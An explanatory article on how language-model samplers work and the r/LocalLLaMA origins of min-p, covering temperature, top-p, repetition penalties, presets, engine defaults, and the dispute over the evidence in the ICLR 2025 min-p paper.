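# r/LocalLLaMA and the invention of min-p, DRY and XTC sampling

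## How a language model picks its next word, and why r/LocalLLaMA argued about it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a separate rule, called the sampler, uses those probabilities to choose the next token. The standard samplers came from corporate and university laboratories. From 2023 on, hobbyists who ran open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on their own computers also designed samplers, which they shared and criticised on the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA. The best known of these are min-p, by a user called kalomaze, and DRY and XTC, by the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who posts as p-e-w.

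### From scores to a word

The raw output of the model at each step is a list of scores, one per token, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, then draws a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

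*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), the paper that brought min-p to an academic audience, uses a passage of fantasy fiction as an example. A woman hisses a threat, her blade flashes in the moonlight, and the passage stops at "The battle that ensued". The first two columns below show the paper's figures, which reproduce a chart by a hobbyist named Maso. Temperature 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. The top-k and top-p columns are calculated from the first column.

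| Next token | T = 1 | T = 3 | Top-k 5, T = 1 | Top-p 0.9, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 70.3% | 11.9% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| lasted | 9.5% | 6.1% | 10.1% | 10.5% |
| between | 6.2% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 6.9% |
| left | 4.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| would | 3.2% | 4.3% | 3.4% | – |
| seemed | 0.5% | 2.3% | – | – |
| all other tokens | 5.8% | 65.3% | – | – |

Dividing every logit by 3 replaces the ratio between any two probabilities with its cube root. At temperature 1, "was" is 7.4 times as likely as "lasted"; at temperature 3, shown in the second column, it is 1.95 times as likely. The tokens stay in the same order, but the tens of thousands outside these six all become more likely relative to "was", and their combined probability rises from 5.8% to 65.3%. About two draws in three at temperature 3 therefore land outside the list. Temperatures below 1 have the opposite effect. A setting of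 0.5 squares the ratios, making "was" 55 times as likely as "lasted", and engines treat a setting of 0 as an instruction to take the most probable token every time. This is called greedy decoding, and Nguyen and colleagues note that it often produces repetitive and generic text.

Truncation removes some tokens from the draw and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, so k = 5 keeps everything down to "would". Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps tokens from the most probable down until their total probability reaches p. In the sword fight example, the running total is 70.3%, 79.8%, 86.0%, 90.5%, so p = 0.9 keeps four tokens. According to Continue's *Is it still necessary to tune an LLM preset*, a short history by a maker of AI coding tools, Facebook's researchers published top-k in May 2018 and a university group followed with top-p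 in April 2019. The group objected that a fixed k suits some sentences and not others. If the model puts 95% on one token, top-p at 0.9 keeps only that token, while top-k at 5 also keeps the next four, however poorly they fit.

### Why alter the probabilities at all

Forum users asked the natural question here. Training is what gives the model these probabilities, so isn't it self-defeating to tamper with them afterwards?

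The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so any token can be drawn, including broken word-endings and stray characters from other alphabets. Each of these tokens in the tail of the distribution is very unlikely, but there are a great many of them. Suppose that together they hold 5% of the probability at each step. The chance of drawing none of them in 100 tokens, a shortish paragraph, is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If they hold only 1%, the chance is still only about 37%. One bad draw can also lead to others, because the model continues from the text already there. NovelAI's *Kevin’s Sampling Laboratory*, a guide from a company that sells AI-assisted fiction writing, warns that a model copies the mistakes and repetitions that a writer leaves in the text.

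Truncation can help a good deal in practice. Nguyen and colleagues gave Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, a set of grade-school maths problems to work through step by step. At temperature 1 with no truncation, it got 17.5% right. Top-p at 0.9 raised that to 27.7%, while top-k barely changed it (17.6%). The gain may be smaller in a story, because a stray token is unusually likely to spoil a chain of arithmetic. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 without truncation raised the score to 29.6%, but it also makes the most likely token more dominant among the good candidates, which a novelist may not want.

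Every cutoff also excludes something usable. "The battle that ensued would" is a good way to continue, but top-p at 0.9 excludes it. According to NovelAI, a loose cutoff leads to mistakes, while a tight one leads to repetitive, simplistic language. The right cutoff depends on how many good continuations the sentence has, which can only be estimated from the shape of the distribution.

### The repetition penalty

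Truncation does little to prevent loops. Once a phrase has appeared twice, a model often gives it a higher probability the third time, so it still passes the cutoff. The usual remedy in 2023 was the repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. The common version divides a positive logit by the penalty and multiplies a negative one by it, so a penalty of 1.0 has no effect and 1.2 is strong.

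In the sword fight example, suppose that "was" has a logit of 20 and has already occurred in the story, as it surely has, while the other candidates have not. A penalty of 1.15 divides its logit down to 17.4. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, this lowers the probability of "was" from 70.3% to about 15% and makes "lasted" the most likely word at 27%. The effect also depends on the absolute size of the logits, which the user never sees. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes how much the division lowers a logit. If "was" had started with a logit of 10 and all the probabilities had been the same, the same penalty would have left it at 39%. This is one reason why a penalty that works well for one model may work badly for another.

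The penalty applies to repeated tokens even when they have to recur, as do full stops, the word "the", a heroine's name, the digits in a table, and the asterisks that role-players put around actions. When all of these become less likely, the model starts dropping articles, running sentences past their natural end, or calling the heroine something else. One forum user with a 7-billion-parameter model reported in late 2023 that a penalty of 1.2 gave bad output, 1.0 let the model repeat itself, and 1.05 was about right. Geechan (2025), in *Samplers Settings and You*, a guide for role-play and story writing, advises 1.03 to 1.08 and warns that higher values risk blunting the prose.

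Weidmann's DRY later addressed the problem by penalising only tokens that would continue a word-for-word repeat. Geechan still prefers the older, plain penalty at a low setting for code blocks and for games that print a character's statistics every turn, saying that it preserves existing formats better than DRY does. The damage to formatting therefore depends partly on how high the penalty is set.

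### People who could change the sampler

Meta released its LLaMA model in February 2023, and r/LocalLLaMA, the forum named after it, appeared within weeks. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) compared the situation that March with the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could run on their own hardware and whose internals developers could change. By mid-June the forum had 30,000 members.

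Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected the forum's 52,518 posts from 10 March 2023 to the end of January 2025, with comments from 61,408 people. They closely read a sample of the most discussed threads, so their account leans towards topics that attracted argument. Forum members ranged from casual users to people in the industry. They ran models at home to keep their data private and to avoid services that changed without notice. Once they owned the hardware, experiments cost them little more than electricity. Many also disliked the content filters of commercial products and used unfiltered models for horror stories and erotic role-play. Long fiction like this is a hard test for a sampler because a session may run for hours and a reader quickly notices when the prose becomes stale or starts to repeat itself.

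Somebody using ChatGPT in a browser can't do anything about that because, as Continue points out, the interface has no sampler settings. The programming interface that OpenAI sold to developers offered temperature, top-p and two penalties but, by June 2021 at the latest, no top-k. Someone who can program and runs a model on their own machine can replace the sampler, which is ordinary code that runs after the model has produced its logits. They don't have to train anything, and they can share the new version with everybody else. Lee and colleagues describe a forum where members routinely posted half-finished work, others complained about what was missing, and somebody built it. One member, tired of updates that broke things, made a separate version of the engine llama.cpp and named it KoboldCpp.

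### The quarrel over presets

Users could change the settings, but they disagreed over what the settings should be. Each engine had its own defaults, so the same model could write well in one program and badly in another, and a user who thought a new model was poor might have been judging the engine's default repetition penalty. The differences have lasted. *LLM Sampling Methods Comparison*, last updated in November 2025, lists a default repetition penalty of 1.0 for llama.cpp and 1.1 for Ollama, another popular engine.

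Users dealt with this by sharing presets, which are saved combinations of settings, usually with a name and a reputation. Most people tuned theirs by feel. The developer known as oobabooga, who wrote the browser interface text-generation-webui, at first included ten presets. To choose them, oobabooga sorted 43 existing presets into clusters and took the one nearest the middle of each, which made the set representative but didn't measure the presets' quality.

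In June 2023 oobabooga tried a better method, the Preset Arena, which showed visitors two responses to the same prompt, produced with different presets, and asked which they preferred. The votes were used to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. There were 241 presets, some of them random combinations, and 17,205 pairs of responses. Vicuna 13B generated the answers to instructions, and LLaMA 13B generated the conversations. The contest drew 7,215 votes, and oobabooga replaced most of the old presets with its winners, according to text-generation-webui's *Replace old presets with the results of Preset Arena*. Text-generation-webui's *Generation Parameters* (2023) ranks Divine Intellect first for instructions, followed by Big O and simple-1. Midnight Enigma won for chat, and simple-1 became the new default.

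This improved on tuning by feel, since the voters didn't know which preset they were looking at. But the votes were split among 241 presets. If they were split evenly, each preset took part in about 60 comparisons, or roughly 30 for each kind of task, and a win rate measured on 30 comparisons has a standard error of about nine percentage points. That is precise enough to identify bad presets but not to tell first place from third, and the winner probably won partly by luck. The forum still came to treat Divine Intellect as the correct answer. Continue was less enthusiastic and thought that a different model or a better prompt usually helps more than a change of preset.

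Divine Intellect is also relevant to another dispute, over how many samplers to use at once. By 2023 users had many to choose from. Besides top-k and top-p, there were typical sampling, which keeps tokens about as surprising as the distribution's average; tail-free sampling, which finds the point where the curve of sorted probabilities flattens; Mirostat, which keeps adjusting its cutoff to hold the text at a chosen level of surprise; and top-A, whose cutoff rises with the square of the top token's probability. Divine Intellect combines seven settings, including a temperature of 1.31, top-k 49, top-p 0.14, top-A and a repetition penalty of 1.17. Simple-1 has only four: temperature 0.7, top-k 20, top-p 0.9 and a repetition penalty of 1.15.

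NovelAI's guide recommends one sampler, or two at most. The more elaborate methods rest on assumptions about the model's original probabilities, and those assumptions fail once another sampler has altered the probabilities. According to the guide, presets with more samplers turn out worse even when experienced people design them, though its author admits he is biased because he has a sampler of his own to recommend. Divine Intellect, the preset that won the Arena, is weaker evidence against this advice than it looks. On the sword-fight distribution, its top-p of 0.14 keeps only "was", which holds about half of the probability even at the preset's temperature of 1.31. The temperature and the other cutoffs therefore have no effect there. Leaving the penalty aside, Divine Intellect is greedy decoding wherever the model gives one word a moderately high probability. Voters may have liked cautious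 text with the loops suppressed, and they might have liked a preset with two settings as well.

The order of the samplers in a long chain also matters, and engines applied them in different orders. If top-p at 0.9 is applied to the sword fight first and temperature 3 second, the model draws from four sensible words, and "was" has a 42% chance. If temperature is applied first, it flattens the distribution, and top-p has to include many unlikely tokens to reach 90%. In the figures that Nguyen and colleagues give for this case, "was" gets 13.1%, and about 62% of the draws go to tokens outside the original six. A user who copied both settings from a forum post could get either result, depending on the engine. When kalomaze presented min-p to the forum in November 2023, it came with advice to leave top-k, typical, tail-free and top-A sampling off.

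## Min-p: a cutoff that moves with the model's confidence

Min-p measures every token against the most probable one. The user sets a base threshold, usually 0.05 or 0.1. At each step the engine keeps the tokens that are at least that fraction as probable as the top token, drops the rest, and rescales the survivors to sum to one. With b for the base threshold and p_max for the probability of the top token, token i stays if

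pᵢ ≥ b × p_max

In the sword-fight example, "was" has a probability of 70.3% at temperature 1, so a threshold of 0.1 puts the cutoff at 7.0%. Only "was" and "lasted" are above it, and after rescaling they have 88% and 12%. A threshold of 0.05 halves the cutoff to 3.5% and keeps four tokens, with "would" just below the cutoff at 3.2%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the same four, so with these settings the two samplers give identical probabilities on this distribution.

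Top-p and min-p differ on other distributions, and kalomaze complained that top-p can be either too strict or too loose. If the top token has 81% and the next one 19%, top-p at 0.80 keeps only the first, although the model would otherwise choose the second about one time in five. Min-p at 0.1 sets the cutoff at 8.1% and keeps both. Top-p is too loose if, for example, two tokens have 44% each and the remaining 12% is spread over 1,200 tokens at 0.01% each. The top two add up to 88%, so top-p at 0.9 admits 200 of the other tokens to reach 90%. Min-p at 0.1 sets the cutoff at 4.4% and keeps only the top two.

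"Confidence" here means only the probability of the top token. When that token has 6%, a threshold of 0.1 puts the cutoff at 0.6%, so up to 157 tokens can pass. When it has 95%, the cutoff rises to 9.5%, which no other token can reach, so min-p becomes greedy decoding. This happens whenever p_max exceeds 1/(1 + b), which is 90.9% for a threshold of 0.1 and 95.2% for 0.05. Another of kalomaze's examples is close to the 90.9% limit, with the top token at 90.1% and the next at 9%. Top-p at 0.90 drops the second token. Min-p at 0.05 keeps it, but min-p at 0.1 drops it because the cutoff is 9.01%.

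### Temperature before or after the cutoff

The order of temperature and top-p matters, and the same is true of min-p. Here a short derivation shows exactly how much. Let dᵢ be the gap between the top token's logit and that of token i. By the softmax formula, token i is exp(−dᵢ/T) times as probable as the top token. If the engine applies temperature first, the token survives when exp(−dᵢ/T) ≥ b, or

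dᵢ ≤ T × ln(1/b)

If the engine applies min-p first, it works on the probabilities at temperature 1, and the condition becomes

dᵢ ≤ ln(1/b)

When min-p runs before temperature, its cutoff doesn't depend on the temperature. Raising the temperature afterwards evens out the probabilities of the remaining tokens but can't bring back a token that min-p has removed. With a threshold of 0.1, a token's logit can be at most 2.3 below the top token's. If a temperature of 3 is applied first, the limit is 6.9.

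| Next token | Probability at T = 1 | Logit gap to "was" | T = 3, then min-p 0.1 | Min-p 0.1, then T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 70.3% | 0 | 18.5% | 66.1% |
| lasted | 9.5% | 2.0 | 9.5% | 33.9% |
| between | 6.2% | 2.4 | 8.2% | – |
| left | 4.5% | 2.7 | 7.4% | – |
| would | 3.2% | 3.1 | 6.6% | – |
| seemed | 0.5% | 4.9 | 3.5% | – |
| all other tokens | 5.8% | – | 46.3% | – |

The fourth column comes from Nguyen and colleagues, whose figures fit a threshold of 0.1. Temperature 3 followed by a threshold of 0.1 keeps the same tokens as a threshold of 0.1³, or 0.001, on the original probabilities. All six listed tokens pass, but unlisted tokens still account for 46% of the draws. That is better than top-p in the same position, where they account for about 62%. Some of the unlisted tokens that min-p keeps may be good choices, since each has at least a thousandth of the original probability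 of "was".

The same paper has a second example, a sentence about rainbows in which the next word is what gets refracted, reflected and dispersed. At temperature 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At temperature 3 with top-p, "light" falls to 38.2%, and most draws produce something else, such as "water" or "moisture". Min-p applied after temperature keeps only "light" and "sunlight", at 80.9% and 19.1%. Min-p applied before temperature would keep only "light", however high the temperature. Below temperature 1, min-p is stricter when applied after temperature. At 0.7, a threshold of 0.05 applied after temperature is as strict as one of 0.12 applied before it.

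Kalomaze put temperature last, both in the comparison shown to the forum and in the code, while Nguyen and colleagues define min-p with temperature first. Kalomaze's order makes some very high temperatures usable. One forum user reported that a 34-billion-parameter model was writing a little story without trouble at temperature 4.59, with min-p at 0.05 and everything else off. With temperature last, min-p first removes every token less than a twentieth as probable as the top one. Temperature then evens out the rest, leaving the most likely token at most 1.9 times as probable as the least likely. With temperature first, the cutoff would have fallen to about a millionth of the top token's original probability, and the story would surely have become incoherent.

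A newer criticism, from Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Min-k Sampling*, is that min-p admits more and more unsuitable tokens as the temperature rises. They want temperature to control variety among the plausible candidates without adding implausible ones, and they call a sampler temperature-invariant if its candidates stay the same at every temperature. Their objection is correct when min-p runs after temperature, but as the second condition above shows, min-p already keeps the same candidates when it runs first. Min-k's remaining advantage is that it selects the same candidates in either order, so it still works as intended if an engine applies temperature first.

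Engines differ in the order in which they apply min-p and temperature. Llama.cpp runs min-p before temperature. vLLM, an engine built for serving many users at once, applies temperature, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. Hugging Face Transformers, the standard Python library for language models, also applies temperature first, as does the engine mistral.rs, according to the *Sampling parameters* section of its documentation. A user who moves a high-temperature preset from llama.cpp to vLLM therefore gets a much looser cutoff from the same temperature and min-p settings. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main benchmarks on vLLM, so their results are for the looser version. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) disputes the value of those results.

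### The code, the post and the replies

Min-p was working code before most of the forum had heard of it. *samplers : Min-P sampler implementation*, by kalomaze, cebtenzzre and llama.cpp's founder, Georgi Gerganov, added it to llama.cpp. The sampler, about twenty lines long, sorts the tokens by probability, multiplies the top probability by the threshold to get a cutoff, and goes down the list until it reaches a token below that cutoff. The change also turned min-p on by default at 0.05, so people who updated the engine began using it even if they didn't know what it was.

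In mid-November 2023 kalomaze, posting as kindacognizant, explained min-p on r/LocalLLaMA in a long post about how badly chosen sampler settings could hurt a good model. kalomaze recommended thresholds between 0.05 and 0.1. By then KoboldCpp also supported min-p, and one reader had assumed that everyone was already using it. Another reader counted 387 upvotes on the post in its first thirteen hours.

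The post's evidence that min-p beat top-p was the argument about cutoffs and a side-by-side comparison of outputs at high temperature. This was enough for many readers. One found min-p about as good as Mirostat and simpler, and planned to switch. Another had dropped an old favourite preset and now used only min-p and kalomaze's dynamic temperature. Some users didn't switch, including one who had never needed anything but tail-free sampling.

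One person who tried the new settings in KoboldCpp, through the chat interface SillyTavern, got chaotic output and wondered whether KoboldCpp supported min-p at all. Another user replied that it worked if every other sampler was off, and suggested starting at temperature 1.5. But with the other samplers off, there is no truncation at all if SillyTavern fails to pass the min-p setting to KoboldCpp. That failure may have caused the chaotic output, because SillyTavern's support for min-p was new and depended on the version of KoboldCpp.

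The most pointed reply came from a user who thought language was too complex for anyone to work out mathematically which sampler was best. This user wanted blind tests like those in oobabooga's Preset Arena.

### Hugging Face asks for data

On 23 November, kalomaze (2023) asked Hugging Face in *Min P style sampling* to add the method to Transformers, and a week later pointed out that llama.cpp, vLLM, ExLlamaV2 and text-generation-webui had all adopted it. João Gante, one of the maintainers, agreed with the idea in principle but was reluctant to add it. Transformers already had typical sampling, epsilon sampling (which drops tokens below a fixed probability) and eta sampling (which lowers that floor when the distribution is flat), all with published benchmarks. Eta sampling had beaten top-p in a blind test with 294 comparisons, but hardly anybody used it. Gante didn't accept adoption by other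 engines as proof of quality. He proposed a blind vote between min-p and top-p with more than 1,000 samples, and offered to publicise it and find the computing power.

Kalomaze replied that the harm comes from rare bad tokens, which an ordinary vote might miss, and described a more direct test, in which the engine always chooses the least likely token that survives the cutoff. In kalomaze's own trial, min-p was clearly better than top-p. The test shows what a cutoff lets through, but it also favors stricter cutoffs, so greedy decoding would pass it perfectly. The result therefore depends on which top-p and min-p values are compared. For the blind vote, kalomaze suggested pairs such as top-p 0.90 with min-p 0.1. On the sword-fight distribution, that top-p setting keeps four tokens and the min-p setting keeps two, so they are not equally strict. Kalomaze also wanted a temperature of 1.0, while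 Gante preferred the 0.7 to 0.8 that most people used.

In April 2024 Nguyen, who was by then writing the paper with kalomaze, presented benchmark runs in place of the vote. The first runs used a min-p of 0.9, which is close to greedy decoding and almost no one would choose for a story. Gante accepted these results on 19 April. Nguyen then posted a comparison at 0.05 and 0.1, the values that SillyTavern users turned out to prefer, and Gante added min-p to Transformers on 9 May.

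The wait annoyed some supporters, one of whom called it unnecessary work to prove what the community already knew. Amy Roberts, another maintainer, answered that every addition has to be maintained for years, and Gante said that other requests and bug fixes had kept him from the thread for two weeks. Their caution seems reasonable for a library of that size, given what had happened with eta sampling. But the evidence that persuaded them was not the kind they had asked for.

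Elsewhere the reception varied. GPT4All's *add min_p sampling parameter* added min-p to the desktop program on 24 February 2024. The next day aikitoria (2024), in *Feature Request*, asked NVIDIA to add it to TensorRT-LLM, the company's engine for its own graphics cards, and to run it before temperature. Two others wrote that min-p made a real difference in their commercial services. By the end of December aikitoria had given up waiting and started a private version, complaining that the setting couldn't be passed all the way through because parts of NVIDIA's code were closed.

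### Earlier versions of the idea

In 2023, forum users already had top-A, a sampler whose cutoff also depends on the top token. It multiplies its setting by the square of the top token's probability, and kalomaze described it as a non-linear version of min-p that seemed, subjectively, to perform worse. With both settings at 0.1, the cutoffs are close when the top token has 95%, at 9.0% for top-A and 9.5% for min-p. When the top token has only 6%, top-A's cutoff falls to 0.036%, compared with 0.6% for min-p. Top-A is therefore far more permissive when the model has many options, which may be why it seemed worse.

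The closer precedent is contrastive decoding, which Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues proposed in a 2022 paper. It scores a token by how much more probable it is under a large model than under a small one. By that score alone, an absurd token can rank highly if it is even less probable under the small model, so Li and colleagues first discard every token below a set fraction of the large model's top probability. Min-p uses the same cutoff. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but say the cutoff is used differently, since min-p needs no second model and only truncates.

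It seems fair to credit Li and colleagues with the formula and Kalomaze with the sampler. Li and colleagues had published the formula as a safeguard inside a method that requires running two models. Kalomaze made it a sampler in its own right, gave it a single setting that a novelist could understand, and got it into the software people were using.

### Dynamic temperature and quadratic sampling

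Two other samplers by kalomaze change the shape of the distribution without removing any tokens. Dynamic temperature picks a new temperature for every token, within a range the user sets. According to *Sampling args in llama-server*, a guide to llama.cpp's settings, a temperature of 1.0 with a range of 0.2 allows values between 0.8 and 1.2. The code raises the temperature when the distribution is flat and lowers it when one token dominates, although the guide describes this the other way round. Quadratic sampling replaces each logit gap d with k × d², where k is a "smoothing factor". At k = 0.25, gaps smaller than 4 shrink and larger ones grow. In the sword fight example, "lasted" would go from about a seventh as probable as "was" to more than a third, while "seemed" would drop from 1/140 to about 1/450. The good candidates become more equal and the tail gets thinner, and changing the temperature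 can't do both. Kalomaze was working on a llama.cpp version of quadratic sampling in May 2024, but the engine's 2026 manual has no settings for it. The manual does have settings for dynamic temperature, which is off by default.

### Min-p in late 2026

Llama.cpp still enables min-p by default, at 0.05 according to Debian's *llama-server* manual, which also lists temperature as the last step in the sampling sequence. Top-k at 40 and top-p at 0.95 run before min-p, but min-p often determines which tokens remain. In the sword fight example, those two leave at least seven tokens, and min-p reduces them to four. vLLM leaves min-p off by default, and according to the *LLM Sampling Parameters Guide* (2025), so does Ollama. The same guide gives llama.cpp's default as 0.1, probably because the engine's help text used to round 0.05 to one decimal place.

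These differences make adoption hard to measure. An engine can offer min-p to many users who never turn it on, and llama.cpp applies it by default, even for people who don't know it exists. Nguyen and colleagues retracted some of their adoption figures after Schaeffer and colleagues challenged them.

Model-specific settings can override the engine's default. *Sampling args in llama-server* recommends a min-p of 0.05 to 0.1 for almost every purpose, but its sample command for Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model from Alibaba, sets min-p to 0 and uses top-k 20 and top-p 0.95 instead. Google's Gemma 4 stores sampling values in the model file. Golem's *Package sample*, part of a small program for running Gemma, reads those values and offers temperature, top-k and top-p but not min-p, with a note that nothing in the program has needed it yet. Storing the settings with the model removes much of the guesswork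 that presets once involved, but it also lets the model's maker, rather than the forum, choose the sampler.

People who rent a model instead of running it themselves have fewer settings to choose from. *Sampling args in llama-server* found no min-p setting in OpenAI's API but found one at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies.

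## The ICLR 2025 paper on min-p and the dispute over its evidence

The benchmark runs that Nguyen showed to Hugging Face came from a project that began as an attempt to make small open models write varied, interesting stories. It became a research paper during a fellowship at Apart Research, an AI safety group. Nguyen and colleagues credit their coauthor Andrew Baker with the original idea and with sharing it among hobbyists, which is what kalomaze did on r/LocalLLaMA. They presented the paper orally at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Its review scores ranked 18th among all submissions.

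### The evidence for min-p

The clearest differences came from GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems on which truncation had already helped Mistral 7B. These are the percentages of problems solved, with temperature applied before truncation:

| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
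| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each score has a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points, so top-p and min-p are effectively tied at temperature 0.7, and min-p's lead at 1.0 is modest. At 1.5, min-p still solves nearly one problem in five, while top-p fails on almost all. But greedy decoding got 39.4%, more than any score in the table. Someone who only wants correct answers is better off with a low temperature, where the choice of sampler hardly matters. Nguyen and colleagues stress that min-p's best result, 40.3% at temperature 0.2, beat greedy decoding. The difference is about 13 problems out of 1,319, less than one standard error, and top-p reached 40.0%.

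They also used GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. At temperature 3, Mistral 7B got 24.6% right with min-p and 0.5% with top-p. Guessing would get 25%, so min-p kept the model's answers readable but no more accurate than guessing. The results for Mistral Large, a much bigger model, are more informative. At temperature 1, both samplers scored about 34%, and at temperature 2, min-p scored 27.5% and top-p 21.2%.

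Min-p is meant to add diversity, so the paper also measured accuracy and diversity together. Mistral 7B answered each maths problem several times, and the majority answer was scored for accuracy. The diversity score measured how widely the correct solutions were spread after another language model turned them into vectors. Across 20 settings for each sampler, min-p offered better combinations of accuracy and diversity than top-p.

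The creative-writing results are based on tests by Ilya Gusev, who shared a comparison of samplers on r/LocalLLaMA in 2024. A small open model, openchat-3.5, wrote the responses, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each one with a response sampled without truncation at temperature 1. Most settings had about 700 comparisons. Min-p at 0.1 and temperature 1.5 won 56.5% of them, give or take 3.7 points, the highest win rate of any setting. A rerun of the same setting with another random seed won 52.9%, which is not clearly above half. At temperature 1, min-p at 0.05 won 52.0% and the best top-p setting won 50.4%, a difference too small to show that either is better.

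At temperature 1.5, top-p settings from 0.9 to 0.98 had win rates of at most 2.1%. The paper's main table also gives plain sampling a win rate of 53.2% at that temperature. Top-p only removes unlikely tokens, so it's hard to see how it could lower the win rate that much. One of these figures probably came from a different set-up.

For the human study, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 70 people through Prolific, a paid survey site, and kept the 54 who passed attention checks. Llama 3 70B wrote stories at temperatures 1, 2 and 3, with a high-diversity pair of settings (top-p 0.9 and min-p 0.05) and a low-diversity pair (top-p 0.1 and min-p 0.2). Participants read three samples from each setting and rated them out of ten for quality and diversity. With the high-diversity pair, min-p scored 8.02 for quality against 7.67 for top-p at temperature 1, and 7.57 against 7.11 at temperature 3. In the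 version that ICLR's reviewers read, Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p scored consistently higher "across all settings".

### The Stanford critique of the human study

A Stanford doctoral student who liked the paper spent three months trying to improve on min-p. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the student came to feel that all samplers were about equally good and that selective reporting could make any of them look best. Schaeffer offered to help set up a stricter comparison. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch published the resulting paper, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, in June 2025 after meeting the min-p authors.

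Their most serious finding was that the reviewed paper left out the participants' scores for stories from plain sampling, a third of all the scores, without mentioning them. After Schaeffer and colleagues raised this, the authors restored the data on 15 March 2025, after the review had ended. They also acknowledged some of their changes in a public comment, which Schaeffer and colleagues call misleading and incomplete. The restored scores weaken the original conclusion, because plain sampling beat the low-diversity setting of min-p on both quality and diversity at temperatures 1 and 2.

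The statistics were also weak. The original test pooled every setting, including top-p at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At temperature 1, that setting's three stories scored only 2.40 for diversity, which lowered top-p's average. The authors told the critics to focus on the high-diversity pair of settings because the other pair was "quite experimental".

Schaeffer and colleagues did so, comparing min-p with top-p and with plain sampling on both quality and diversity at each temperature, for a total of twelve tests. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the usual 5% level. Running more tests makes a false positive more likely, so a Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by twelve. After this correction, min-p's only significant lead was over plain sampling, in quality at temperature 3. None of its leads over top-p remained significant.

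This doesn't prove that the samplers are equal, since min-p had the higher average in all twelve comparisons. But every participant read the same three samples, so having 54 participants doesn't correct for unusually good or bad stories. Plain sampling has no threshold to set, so its scores beside the two pairs of settings in the restored data are repeats of the same condition, and the differences between them give an idea of how much luck was involved. At temperature 1 the repeats differ by 0.41 for quality and 0.58 for diversity, and nine of min-p's twelve leads are smaller than that.

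The participants' written comments were also inconclusive. The reviewed paper reported that participants often found min-p's stories more coherent and creative. The critics sorted the comments by hand and found that more participants preferred plain sampling than preferred min-p, which was only slightly ahead of top-p. A later version of the paper says only that the feedback was varied.

### The second human study

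Nguyen and colleagues replied with a new study, this time on vLLM, with temperature applied first. They used more common top-p settings and longer stories, and told participants to penalise incoherence, because people in the original study had given 7 or 8 out of ten to broken prose. The quality scores were:

| Temperature | Plain sampling | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
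| 1 | 7.43 | 6.67 | 7.57 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 7.37 | 7.50 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 5.80 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

At temperature 3, min-p at 0.1 scored 5.80 against 1.23 for top-p at 0.9. That gap is far too large to be noise among the participants, and it is consistent with the maths results. The smaller gaps at temperature 1 are less reliable because each setting now had just one story. Min-p's protection also depended on its setting, since the looser 0.05 collapsed at temperature 3 along with everything else.

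Schaeffer and colleagues answered that min-p clearly outperforms the alternatives only at high temperatures, where its own stories are worse than at lower ones. A writer who wants the best story can stay at temperature 1, where plain sampling and top-p do about as well. A higher temperature might still be useful if it made the stories more diverse. Nguyen and colleagues report a diversity score of 7.80 for min-p at 0.05 and temperature 2, the highest in the study and well above its 6.63 at temperature 1. The critics calculated 5.80 from the published raw data, but the later version of the paper still has 7.80. If the critics are right, the study offers little evidence that raising the temperature made the stories more diverse.

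The authors attribute the small differences in the original study to Hugging Face Transformers, which they say applied temperature after truncation. That isn't the library's usual order, and it can't be the whole explanation. Plain sampling doesn't truncate, so the order couldn't affect it, yet its quality score at temperature 2 fell from about 7.8 in the original study to about 1 in the new one. Something else probably limited the choice of tokens in the original study, perhaps the top-k of 50 that Transformers has long applied by default.

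### Equal tuning, win rates and GitHub stars

The critics also ran their own experiment on GSM8K. They tested nine models, each in a raw version and one trained to follow instructions, using plain sampling, top-k, top-p and min-p at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. Each truncation sampler had six settings, and every run was repeated with three random seeds. The experiment and a later rerun took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs. To give the samplers equal tuning, Schaeffer and colleagues picked the same number of configurations at random for each one, kept its best score, and averaged over 150 repetitions. They did this for every number of configurations from 1 to 100.

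The sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and top-p did better for the other three. The min-p authors objected that the prompts used a format meant only for Llama models. The critics had copied that format from the authors' own notebook, but they reran the sweep with the standard format. The results were nearly the same, except that min-p now did better for two of 12 models, both from Google's Gemma 2 family.

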